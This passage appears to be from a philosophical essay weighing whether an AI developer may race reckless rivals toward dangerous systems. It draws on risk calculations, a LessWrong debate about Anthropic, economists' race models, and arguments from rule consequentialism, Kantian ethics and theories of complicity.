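Racing lowers the total risk by one percentage point, an enormous benefit if a catastrophe could kill billions of people. But if hurrying raises the rival's risk from 0.25 to 0.30, the total risk when the developer races is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, and holding back is safer.

Racing stops being safer if the rival's hurried risk exceeds 0.27, the developer's own hurried risk exceeds 0.12, or the developer's chance of winning falls below about 43 per cent. The first two limits are only 0.02 from the table's figures, and nobody can estimate the risk from an unbuilt system that precisely.

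The table also leaves out the policy of holding back and responding. If the developer could reduce the rival's risk from 0.20 to 0.18 by publishing evidence or alerting a regulator, the total would be 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.005 = 0.167. That is lower than the total from racing, and the developer would not have to break the norm.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Mikhail Samin began a long argument about these questions on the forum LessWrong, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, by urging Anthropic's employees to stop making its models more capable. He said many of them would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. He disagreed because he thought that, by competing, Anthropic was making AI more likely to kill everyone, and to do so sooner. He had no strong view about employees who worked on safety.

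One critic replied that if Anthropic disappeared, investors would pay other companies to do the same research, and those companies would lobby harder against regulation. Another suggested that someone at Anthropic might put the chance of doom at 15 per cent if Anthropic builds AGI and 30 per cent if another company does. That person might also expect Anthropic to use its position to influence laws and set an example that competitors would copy.

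Someone pointed out in Samin's thread that these figures leave out the chance that Anthropic won't be first, and the chance that other companies will build AGI anyway after Anthropic has. If another company is certain to follow, and the two risks are independent, the chance of doom is 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or about 40 per cent, which is worse than if the other company had built it alone. The calculation with two developers has the same weakness. An overtaken rival might still finish its own system, at the same risk as before, and racing is safer only if the chance of that is below about 11 per cent. The developer could answer that its own system would help to contain the rival's, but it would need evidence for that too.

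The participants also disagreed about whether other people's racing could justify an exception to a moral rule. An opponent of racing imagined an assassin who is about to kill two people but offers to spare one if you kill the other. If you accept, he said, you are still a murderer. He thought that building a machine that could cause extinction was wrong in the same way, even for someone slightly more likely than their rivals to stop in time. He reasoned that people can't calculate all the consequences of their acts, so they make better decisions if they rule out certain acts altogether.

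His opponent answered that this only moved the disagreement from the consequences of acts to the consequences of rules. Ordinary morality already makes exceptions, such as when people consent to a risk or when someone is attacking you. He proposed another for cases where a terrible outcome may well happen anyway. If you believe you can make it less likely, even after allowing for your biases, you may do things that also increase the risk in other ways.

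He seems right that defending rules by their results raises this question. But such a defence also requires us to judge his exception as a rule, by what would happen if everyone in Anthropic's position accepted it, not only by whether it gives the right answer when the person using it is correct.

### Whether careful people should leave

Employees face a smaller version of the same choice. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says many safety researchers feel trapped, because if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that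 AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff who stayed had publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. In his open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he says each American company believes it must win because only it will use AI morally. He rejects this and the argument that the United States must beat China, because he thinks no company in either country is prepared to build such systems safely. He also thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship.

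Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. He also admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He has an interest in the advice he gives, since the letter also recruits for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

His advice goes further than Samin's. An obvious objection is that companies will become more careless if their most careful employees leave. This objection applies most to employees with the power to stop a dangerous training run. Those whose warnings never change a decision may do more good at an organisation like METR. Others have stayed and asked for outside help. Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had signed a statement asking the American government to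 help them slow the pace.

### What economists' models of the race find

Economists have modeled what self-interested companies would do in such a race. Their models help test the factual claims in the argument for racing, though they can't show what anyone ought to do.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each company chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve a company's chance of winning, but can also make it more likely that somebody crosses an unknown threshold and destroys everyone. In the model, that danger depends only on the loosest company's choice. A company that is stricter than its loosest rival can therefore relax to the rival's level and improve its chance of winning without making anyone less safe.

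Polborn concludes that in equilibrium (where no company would gain by changing its choice alone) all the companies adopt the same restrictions. Whether a given level of restriction can last depends only on the most reckless company, the one that values winning most compared with avoiding catastrophe. If a slight technical lead almost guarantees victory, the companies drop all restrictions, even if they care far more about survival than about winning.

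This is probably the best formal support for the view that a developer may as well match a reckless rival. But it assumes that a second loosely restricted system adds no danger beyond that of the first. If the two systems could fail in different ways, as in the example of the five developers with independent 3 per cent risks, matching the rival makes a catastrophe more likely.

The models differ on whether a greater danger makes companies hold back. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the danger has no effect on a company's decision to wait or go ahead, because the catastrophe enters every company's payoff in the same way and so cancels out. That reasoning is of little use to a developer that claims to be safer than its rival, because if the claim is true, the risk depends on which of them goes first.

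Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that greater danger does encourage restraint. In their model two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Let *α* measure how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, *β* how strongly its rival's capability lowers them, and *λ* how dangerous a race would be. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, there are three possibilities:

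- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- If *λ* is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, joint restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with *λ* = 0.9 in which a small leader faces a rival that will never slow down. The leader gets 0.3448 by racing throughout, and 0.3396 by advancing only as fast as safety does until the rival catches up and then racing. Racing from the start is therefore better by only about 1.5 per cent. Above the upper cutoff, a leader does better to slow down for a while even against a rival that always races. So a rival's determination to race is not always a good reason to race, even for a firm that cares only about profit. These firms also ignore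 the harm to everybody else, and counting it would make restraint more attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable models, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, better information about rivals could therefore lead firms to hold back together instead of racing.

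In Polborn's model, adding competitors reduces recklessness. Companies can sustain a shared level of restriction only if *απ*(*N* − 1) ÷ [*N*(*N* + *π*)] is no greater than the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when one company loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent. Here *N* is the number of companies, *π* is how much the most reckless one values winning compared with avoiding catastrophe, and *α* is how decisive a technical lead is. With *α* = 1 and *π* = 0.1, the left side is about 0.024 for two companies and 0.016 for five, so the temptation to loosen restrictions is about a third weaker with five companies than with two.

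Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds instead that each company races harder when there are more competitors. In Gan's model, a company considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and that share shrinks as competitors join. In Polborn's model, a company that becomes looser on safety than all the others faces all the added risk. A developer therefore can't assume that entering a race will make the others race less hard.

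Gan's three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4 per cent. These inputs come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of real companies. A developer that really raced for the public's sake would not need commercial leadership, and on Gan's main figures, ending competition for it would remove more than nine tenths of the difference in risk.

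None of these four models includes a careful company that makes the world safer by winning. The closest is an older model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), which Polborn contrasts with his own. In it, only one team ever succeeds, and only that team's precautions determine whether there is a catastrophe. The case for racing depends heavily on assumptions like these being true.

### Would holding back change the rival's mind?

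Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler payoff table to argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They then reduce the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it is so dangerous. They also reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because even a winner may not be able to dominate its rivals. Other countries could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

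On these revised figures, however, racing never does worse than holding back. It scores the same if the other side holds back (3 either way) and better if the other side races (1 against 0). So their conclusion depends on their further claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If the rival is certain to race when you do, racing gives you 1, while holding back gives you an expected 3(1 − *b*), where *b* is the probability that the rival races anyway. Holding back is then better if *b* is below two thirds. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, but the same reasoning would apply with other numbers.

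They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no real country or company is that predictable. Many people in the industry seem less hopeful. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that company leaders want someone to defuse the race but generally don't believe anyone can. If they all think so, each may race because of that belief and see the others' racing as confirming it.

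### The rule "race when you judge a rival reckless"

A rule consequentialist has to ask what would happen if developers in general accepted this rule. Each would apply it according to its own opinion of the others. If Bengio is right that every American company thinks only it can be trusted, most of them must be wrong.

Suppose that two developers are equally careful, but each mistakes the other for the reckless rival in the calculation. If both held back, the risk would be 0.05 whoever arrived first. Each calculates that racing would lower the risk from 0.185 to 0.175, so both race, and the actual risk doubles to 0.10. The rule lowers the risk by 0.01 when a developer is right about its rival, but raises it by 0.05 when two careful developers misjudge each other. It would reduce risk overall only if developers were right more than five times for every such mistake. They would have to be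 right even more often to make up for the burden of teaching the rule and for the companies that would use it as an excuse.

The race to build the atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. The Americans feared that Germany would build it first. But Polborn cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled that Hitler decided not to pursue the weapon partly because of doubts about whether anyone could control a chain reaction.

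Some American scientists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn thinks such precision was unrealistic, but Compton at least set a limit that didn't depend on what Germany was doing. The developer's risk of 0.10 when it hurries is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

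People using the LessWrong exception are meant to allow for their own biases, but each company still decides whether it has allowed for them enough. The ideal code would therefore exclude this exception too. At most, the code's disaster clause might permit a developer to race if independent experts had confirmed that this would make everyone much safer, and only while it did so.

The case for that exception would be stronger if inspectors confirmed that the rival has no working safeguards, or if there were good evidence that an overtaken rival would stop. It would also be stronger if the rival didn't hurry in response. If the rival's risk stayed at 0.20, racing would reduce the total to 0.15, and developers would need to be right only about 59 per cent of the time for the general rule to do more good than harm. Evidence that companies regularly misjudge one another, or that a race makes all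 of them cut corners, would count against even the narrow exception.

### People who have not agreed to the risk

In the table, the developer has a 0.005 chance of causing a catastrophe itself if it holds back and a 0.05 chance if it races. Racing makes the world slightly safer overall only because it makes the rival less likely to arrive first. Which company the risks come from doesn't matter to someone who simply adds them up, but it matters to a Kantian, because the developer is answerable for a tenfold increase in the danger it imposes on people who haven't released it from any obligation.

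Those same people would benefit from the lower total, but a Kantian would still want the developer to ask them first. One participant in the LessWrong exchange suggested that when a company loudly explains the danger it is creating, it is doing something more like asking for consent than justifying itself. Another said that if Anthropic's leaders believe they must build something so dangerous, they should say so and urge the American government to stop everyone, including them, from building it.

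A developer that did this would treat the public with much more respect than one that raced in secret. Still, people who don't object haven't necessarily agreed. Most would never hear the announcement, and a legislature that fails to pass a law hasn't voted to accept the risk. People also can't consent to what companies hide from them, and Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out.

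More evidence that the rival is reckless would not by itself change the Kantian verdict, because it has no bearing on what the public has agreed to. Permission from a public body that had seen the developer's estimates and answered to the people at risk would make a real difference, though even a vote in Congress could give permission only on behalf of Americans. Proof that the developer's own system was no more dangerous than activities the law already allows, such as flying, would also make a real difference. If there were no time to ask anyone and the reduction in risk were large and well established, the developer could compare itself to a surgeon operating on an unconscious patient. A reduction of one percentage point, calculated by a company that wants to win, falls well short of that standard.

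## Does one developer's restraint matter if the others go on?

A developer with no wish to win a race may still wonder what it achieves by staying out of one. Its argument for joining in would have three steps:

- If it holds back, its rivals will build the same dangerous system anyway, at about the same time and with the same risk.
- Holding back costs it money, staff and influence.
- Nobody has to make a sacrifice that prevents no harm.

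The strength of this argument depends on what restraint would do. Restraint might have no effect, or a small chance of a large one, for example if one more careful company would be enough to establish the safety norm. It might also make things worse by handing the lead to someone more reckless, but a developer who says so is relying on the argument for racing instead.

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says truthfully that if he doesn't, someone else will. The same excuse would cover a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber, since somebody can always be found for such work. Most people won't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks anyone who judges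 acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

The scientist's excuse works because the laboratory has one vacancy, and another chemist will do the same research if he turns it down. A developer that holds back leaves no such vacancy, because its two reckless rivals would train their systems regardless. Its own untested run would be an extra one. At the 3 per cent risk per run used earlier, a third run raises the total risk from about 6 to about 9 per cent, so the first step of the argument is false. That step would be true if one reckless company were certain to cause the disaster anyway, or if the rivals took over the developer's chips and engineers and used them just as it would have done.

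The developer might reply that its contribution is too small to count. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They begin to feel guilty, so the next week each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. He doesn't extend this to cases with a sharp threshold, such as an election, in which most votes don't affect who wins.

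### The chance of being decisive

Suppose the safety norm takes hold only if at least three of the five developers keep it, perhaps because customers and regulators then treat it as the industry's standard. One developer must choose before it knows what the other four will do, and each of them will keep the norm with probability 0.3, independently of the rest. Its choice determines whether the norm takes hold only if exactly two of the other four keep it. There are six ways to choose two developers from four, so the probability of this is 6 × 0.3² × 0.7², or about 0.26. If each of the others keeps the norm with probability 0.1 instead, the probability that the developer's choice is decisive falls to about 0.05.

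A 5 per cent chance of being decisive can still matter a great deal. If the norm would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, a developer with that chance reduces the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point by holding back. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, that saves an expected 2,400 lives.

Learning that two rivals have already broken the norm can make the developer's restraint more important than it was before anyone had acted. The norm can now take hold only if the developer and both remaining companies keep it. If each of those two is 80 per cent likely to do so, the developer is decisive with probability 0.8², or 0.64. After a third breach, its restraint would be useless for this purpose because the norm could no longer take hold.

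The assumption of independence is doubtful because the companies share investors, read the same news and answer to the same governments. Suppose there is an even chance that the political climate makes each of the other four 60 per cent likely to keep the norm, and an even chance that none of them will. Each is still 30 per cent likely overall to keep it, but the developer's chance of being decisive falls from 26 to 17 per cent. If the other four always acted alike, they would never split two against two, and the developer would never be decisive.

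Companies also respond to one another. Glover describes spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. If the developer's restraint raised each rival's probability of keeping the norm from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance that the norm takes hold would rise from 0.08 to 0.52, a gain of 0.44. If rivals instead saw an opportunity to get ahead and each one's probability fell to 0.2, the gain would be only 0.10.

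Glover thinks a scientist who refuses weapons work on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of his profession, and can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. He admits that an obscure scientist with a large family to support might have too little influence for these benefits to decide whether he should refuse. The leading AI developers are well known, and their competitors watch them closely.

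### What rivals did when one company went first

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the largest version of its language model GPT-2, because people might use it to produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages. That August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the model, and OpenAI released the full version in November. The delay gave people some months to prepare, but it did not stop others from building the same kind of model.

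Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 but chose not to release it at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. A rival went ahead while Anthropic held back, but Anthropic had not publicly asked other companies to wait, so this was hardly a test of whether they would follow its example.

Safety policies seem to have spread more easily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Government pressure, rather than Anthropic's example, could explain much of this sequence. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

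The later history is less encouraging. In April 2025 OpenAI added its clause about rivals without comparable safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. Late in 2026 the companies began to respond to each other more constructively. Four days after OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on capability, Anthropic published its own loss figures and offered to collaborate. However, both had signed the White House accord two months earlier, and publishing figures is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Anthropic's six-week training delay and its pause in releases are larger sacrifices, but too recent to show whether competitors will follow.

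These few cases are very weak evidence about cause and effect. Nobody can observe what the rivals would have done otherwise, and laws, summits and public opinion were affecting all of them at once. Better evidence would be a rival that gave up something valuable soon after another company did, without outside pressure, or internal documents in which executives cited a competitor's restraint as their reason. A developer can't tell from the record so far whether its restraint is worth 0.44 or 0.10 in the example. The record supports the view that companies copy published policies more than the view that they copy costly delays.

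### When keeping the rule is useless

Even if the developer knows that its restraint will have no effect, rule consequentialists can still call it wrong to break the norm, because they judge the consequences of the code rather than those of the single act. If each of the five companies kept the norm with probability 0.9, it would take hold about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent at a probability of 0.3. Hooker would judge the rule by the first figure, even if the second describes the developer's actual situation.

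The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this sort of reasoning rule worship. If a rule matters only because of the good it does, it seems irrational to keep it when you know keeping it will do no good. *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism* (Woodard 2007) describes a similar complaint that a simple version of the theory would require people to "let the heavens fall" before taking account of others' refusal to cooperate.

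Rule consequentialists can avoid the charge by making a concession. Parfit's rule against useless sacrifices would release the developer if its restraint really achieved nothing. But they can still deny that the developer may decide this for itself. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of Glover's paper for students, Glover holds that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He also considers the worry that people who believed this would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour, so it might be better if only a few people knew it. A rule consequentialist of Hooker's kind would not accept a secret permission, because he judges permissions by what happens when nearly everyone accepts them. The ideal code might therefore release a developer only after outsiders had checked its evidence, as with the disaster clause.

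Christopher Woodard offers an explanation of why one might have a reason to keep the rule anyway. In a review of Woodard's book *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation*, Lawlor (2009) quotes his definition of a pattern-based reason, which is a reason for or against an act that comes from the good or bad consequences of a larger pattern the act is part of. An act-based reason, by contrast, comes from the act itself, including what it causes. Suppose two walkers find a barely conscious man on a remote path. The best thing they can do together may be for one to keep him awake while the other goes for help, and each then has a reason to play her part in that pattern.

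Woodard thinks rule consequentialism makes most sense as a theory of pattern-based reasons, because it is otherwise mysterious why a rule's value should bear on a single act. He also holds that we can have these reasons even when others are wholly unwilling to cooperate. On this view, the developer has some reason to hold back because universal restraint would be good, even if it knows the other companies will never join in.

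That reason need not be decisive. Woodard says everyone should accept act-based reasons as well, and he criticises rule consequentialists for weighing the two only by how much harm keeping the rule would do. Suppose I can spare you some pain by telling a lie. I may be required to lie, and yet be permitted to tell the truth if the pain would be mine, even if it would be somewhat worse. So it also matters who would be harmed, and perhaps whether they consent to the harm or deserve it. If Woodard is right, a developer's lost revenue gives it less reason to break the safety norm than an equal loss to the public would. He criticises only theories that judge rules by compliance, so his objection doesn't apply directly to Hooker's.

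Podgorski accepts pattern-based reasons only for patterns that exist, or that would exist if the person acted in a certain way. If you drive the getaway car for a robbery, you take part in it, which is a reason not to drive even if the robbers would manage without you. But a pattern that no one else will help create gives you no reason to act, just as the landmines in his example give you no reason to act if nothing you do could set them off.

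This seems to remove Woodard's reason for holding back, since the five developers will never all keep the norm. But Podgorski's own example supplies another reason. The two reckless companies are already engaged in a dangerous practice, and a developer that trained past the agreed level would be joining them. Podgorski notes that it is much clearer that we should stay out of a wrong that others will complete anyway than that we should do our part in a good project that others have made futile. Keeping the norm mostly means staying out of such a wrong. By contrast, paying for a shared testing laboratory that no other company will use would be futile, so the developer could reasonably refuse.

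### Two surgeons go golfing

In *Prime Justice*, Estlund (2017) describes two surgeons, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch then stitches the wound. If Slice operates and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony instead of painlessly. Each surgeon will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't operate, since Patch won't be there, and Patch has no wound to stitch. The patient dies needlessly, but it is hard to say which surgeon did wrong.

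Estlund sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- It is morally wrong if the surgeons leave the patient to die.
- If something is morally wrong, somebody had an obligation to act differently.
- Neither surgeon had an obligation to act differently.

Estlund leaves the puzzle unsolved in that essay. In a later chapter, *The Puzzle of Plural Obligation* (2019), he considers whether a moral requirement can hold over several people even if they don't form a group agent and regardless of whether any one of them has an obligation. Podgorski doubts that Slice acts wrongly, because operating alone would be futile at best.

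Regan's theory of cooperation suggests a different answer, because neither surgeon was willing to cooperate. Each would have gone golfing even if the other had turned up at the hospital. Both are at fault for that unwillingness, and Slice can't excuse it by pointing out that Patch was just as unwilling.

A developer that says its restraint would be futile is open to the same criticism if it would have gone ahead even if the others had stopped. It can defend itself by showing that it offered to stop if the others did, agreed to inspections and looked for partners.

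The developers also differ from the surgeons in that Slice would hurt his patient by doing his part alone, whereas a developer that keeps the norm alone usually avoids adding a danger of its own. The surgeons' case better fits a developer that would make things worse by withdrawing, for instance because only its researchers can find the faults in its rivals' systems.

Estlund uses another character, Professor Procrastinate, to show that such predictions are a weak excuse when they concern one's own conduct. The professor ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. Since he won't write it even if he accepts, he ought to decline. But this second duty exists only because he is going to violate the first, which still applies. Similarly, a company that is determined to train past the agreed level ought at least to warn the public, but even if it does, it still has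 a duty to test its safeguards.

### Wrongs that make nothing worse

A Kantian can reject the assumption that an act must make things worse to wrong someone. If a stranger reads your diary while you are out and puts it back, he has wronged you, even if you never find out. A murderer can't defend himself by proving that someone else would have killed the victim anyway. Similarly, if a developer wrongs people by endangering them with an untested training run, it does so whether or not a rival would have endangered them just as much. This argument covers the developer's own acts and leaves open whether it is also implicated in what its rivals do.

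*The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* (Williams, 2018) gives a Kantian account of complicity that doesn't depend on making a difference. Its main example is climate change, to which people contribute by driving, flying or just using their country's electricity, though no individual's contribution has a discernible effect. Williams argues that people who take part in a practice still lend it moral support, because on his reading of Kant we create a shared way of life by acting together, and some ways of life are deeply unjust.

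On this account, complicity can be impossible to avoid. Williams borrows an example from Lucy Allais about a beggar in a society that doesn't guarantee everyone enough to live on. A rich passer-by who gives the beggar money still can't give him what he is owed, a way to live without depending on anyone's goodwill. Williams doesn't think people like the passer-by are guilty, exactly, and he accepts that some participants are far more culpable than others. An AI developer has much less excuse than the passer-by, because it can refuse to begin an untested training run.

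Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, argues that silence can also make someone complicit. Agatha tells her roommate Brianna how she plans to cheat in an exam. Brianna hopes she won't do it but only nods along. Agatha would have cheated whatever Brianna said, but Donohue thinks Brianna still shares some responsibility for the cheating because she failed in her duty to talk it through honestly. Donohue recognises that others would hold Brianna responsible only for her silence. On either view, she did something wrong.

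If Donohue is right, a developer that keeps the safety norm but says nothing about a breach it knows of can still be complicit in that breach. It would then have a reason to object as well as hold back, even if its rivals are sure to ignore the objection. Donohue also thinks that actions can express approval. The driver of a getaway car acts as though the robbery were permissible, and a developer that matched its rivals would likewise be treating their breach as permissible.

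### Budolfson's challenge

In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson argues that no familiar deontological theory (one on which some acts are wrong whatever their results) can handle cases in which one person makes no difference. His main examples involve shoppers. If buying a factory-farmed chicken has no effect on how many chickens suffer, the shopper hasn't harmed an animal in the ordinary sense. Budolfson holds producers and government policy primarily responsible for the cruelty, because Australians and New Zealanders buy meat much as Americans do, yet their farm animals generally live in better conditions.

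He thinks a general ban on complicity would forbid far too much. Oil companies routinely violate people's rights, and almost everything in a shop arrived by lorry, so we would have to stop buying nearly everything. He also doesn't think Kant's universal-law test helps. A shopper could act on the maxim of harming nobody, supporting just laws and otherwise pursuing her own interests. Everyone could act on that maxim, but it doesn't clearly rule out buying the chicken.

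Tests based on what would happen if everyone did the same have a further problem. Budolfson imagines a huge stampede that will kill more and more people unless everyone stops. Hardly anyone will stop, and a person who does will almost certainly be trampled without helping anybody. It would be best if everyone stopped, but she should obviously keep running. A theory that requires her to stop is a terrible guide to action, and one that permits her to keep running because of what the others are doing seems to permit the shopper to buy the chicken for the same reason.

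Budolfson proposes that an act is more objectionable the more essential the harm behind it is to its success. We judge this by asking how different the world would have to be for the same act to succeed without the harm. A change in regulations could remove most of the harm behind a can of vegetables without changing the vegetables. But suppose a manufacturer makes a skin cream by killing people and extracting a substance from their bodies, and each victim supplies enough for 100,000 bottles. Another cream works almost as well, and its suppliers' ordinary misconduct does as much harm per bottle. Even if buying one bottle of either has no effect on anyone, Budolfson thinks you must choose the second cream, because nobody could make the first without killing.

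His account also explains why an objection can weaken over time. In 1942 doctors could use the results of certain Nazi experiments only because the experimenters had violated people's rights. Today researchers could easily get the same knowledge in other ways, so the objection to using it is no longer strong.

Budolfson doesn't discuss AI companies, and his argument excuses a developer less than one might expect. He accepts that producers, such as factory farmers, do harm in the ordinary sense, and a developer that trains a dangerous system is a producer. The developer also isn't much like the runner in the stampede. She would die if she stopped, whereas the developer would lose business, and the developer endangers bystanders by going on.

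Budolfson's argument applies better to the people around a reckless developer, such as its customers. Someone who uses its chatbot to plan a holiday probably has no effect on its next training run. The company could also have offered much the same chatbot after testing its safeguards, so on his account the danger is not essential to what the customer is doing, and the reason against using the chatbot is fairly weak. The reason against investing would be stronger for someone whose expected profit depended on the company beating its rivals by skipping the tests, since that plan could not succeed without the added danger.

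The proposal would give odd results if we applied it to developers by itself. It would judge a company that could easily have tested its safeguards but didn't less harshly than one for which testing was nearly impossible, because the danger was less essential to the first company's product. Most people would blame the first company more. Budolfson can avoid this by judging developers under the ordinary rule against harming others and keeping his principle for people whose own acts do no harm. But then the case against a developer's own training run depends on the danger the run creates, and the principle adds little to it.
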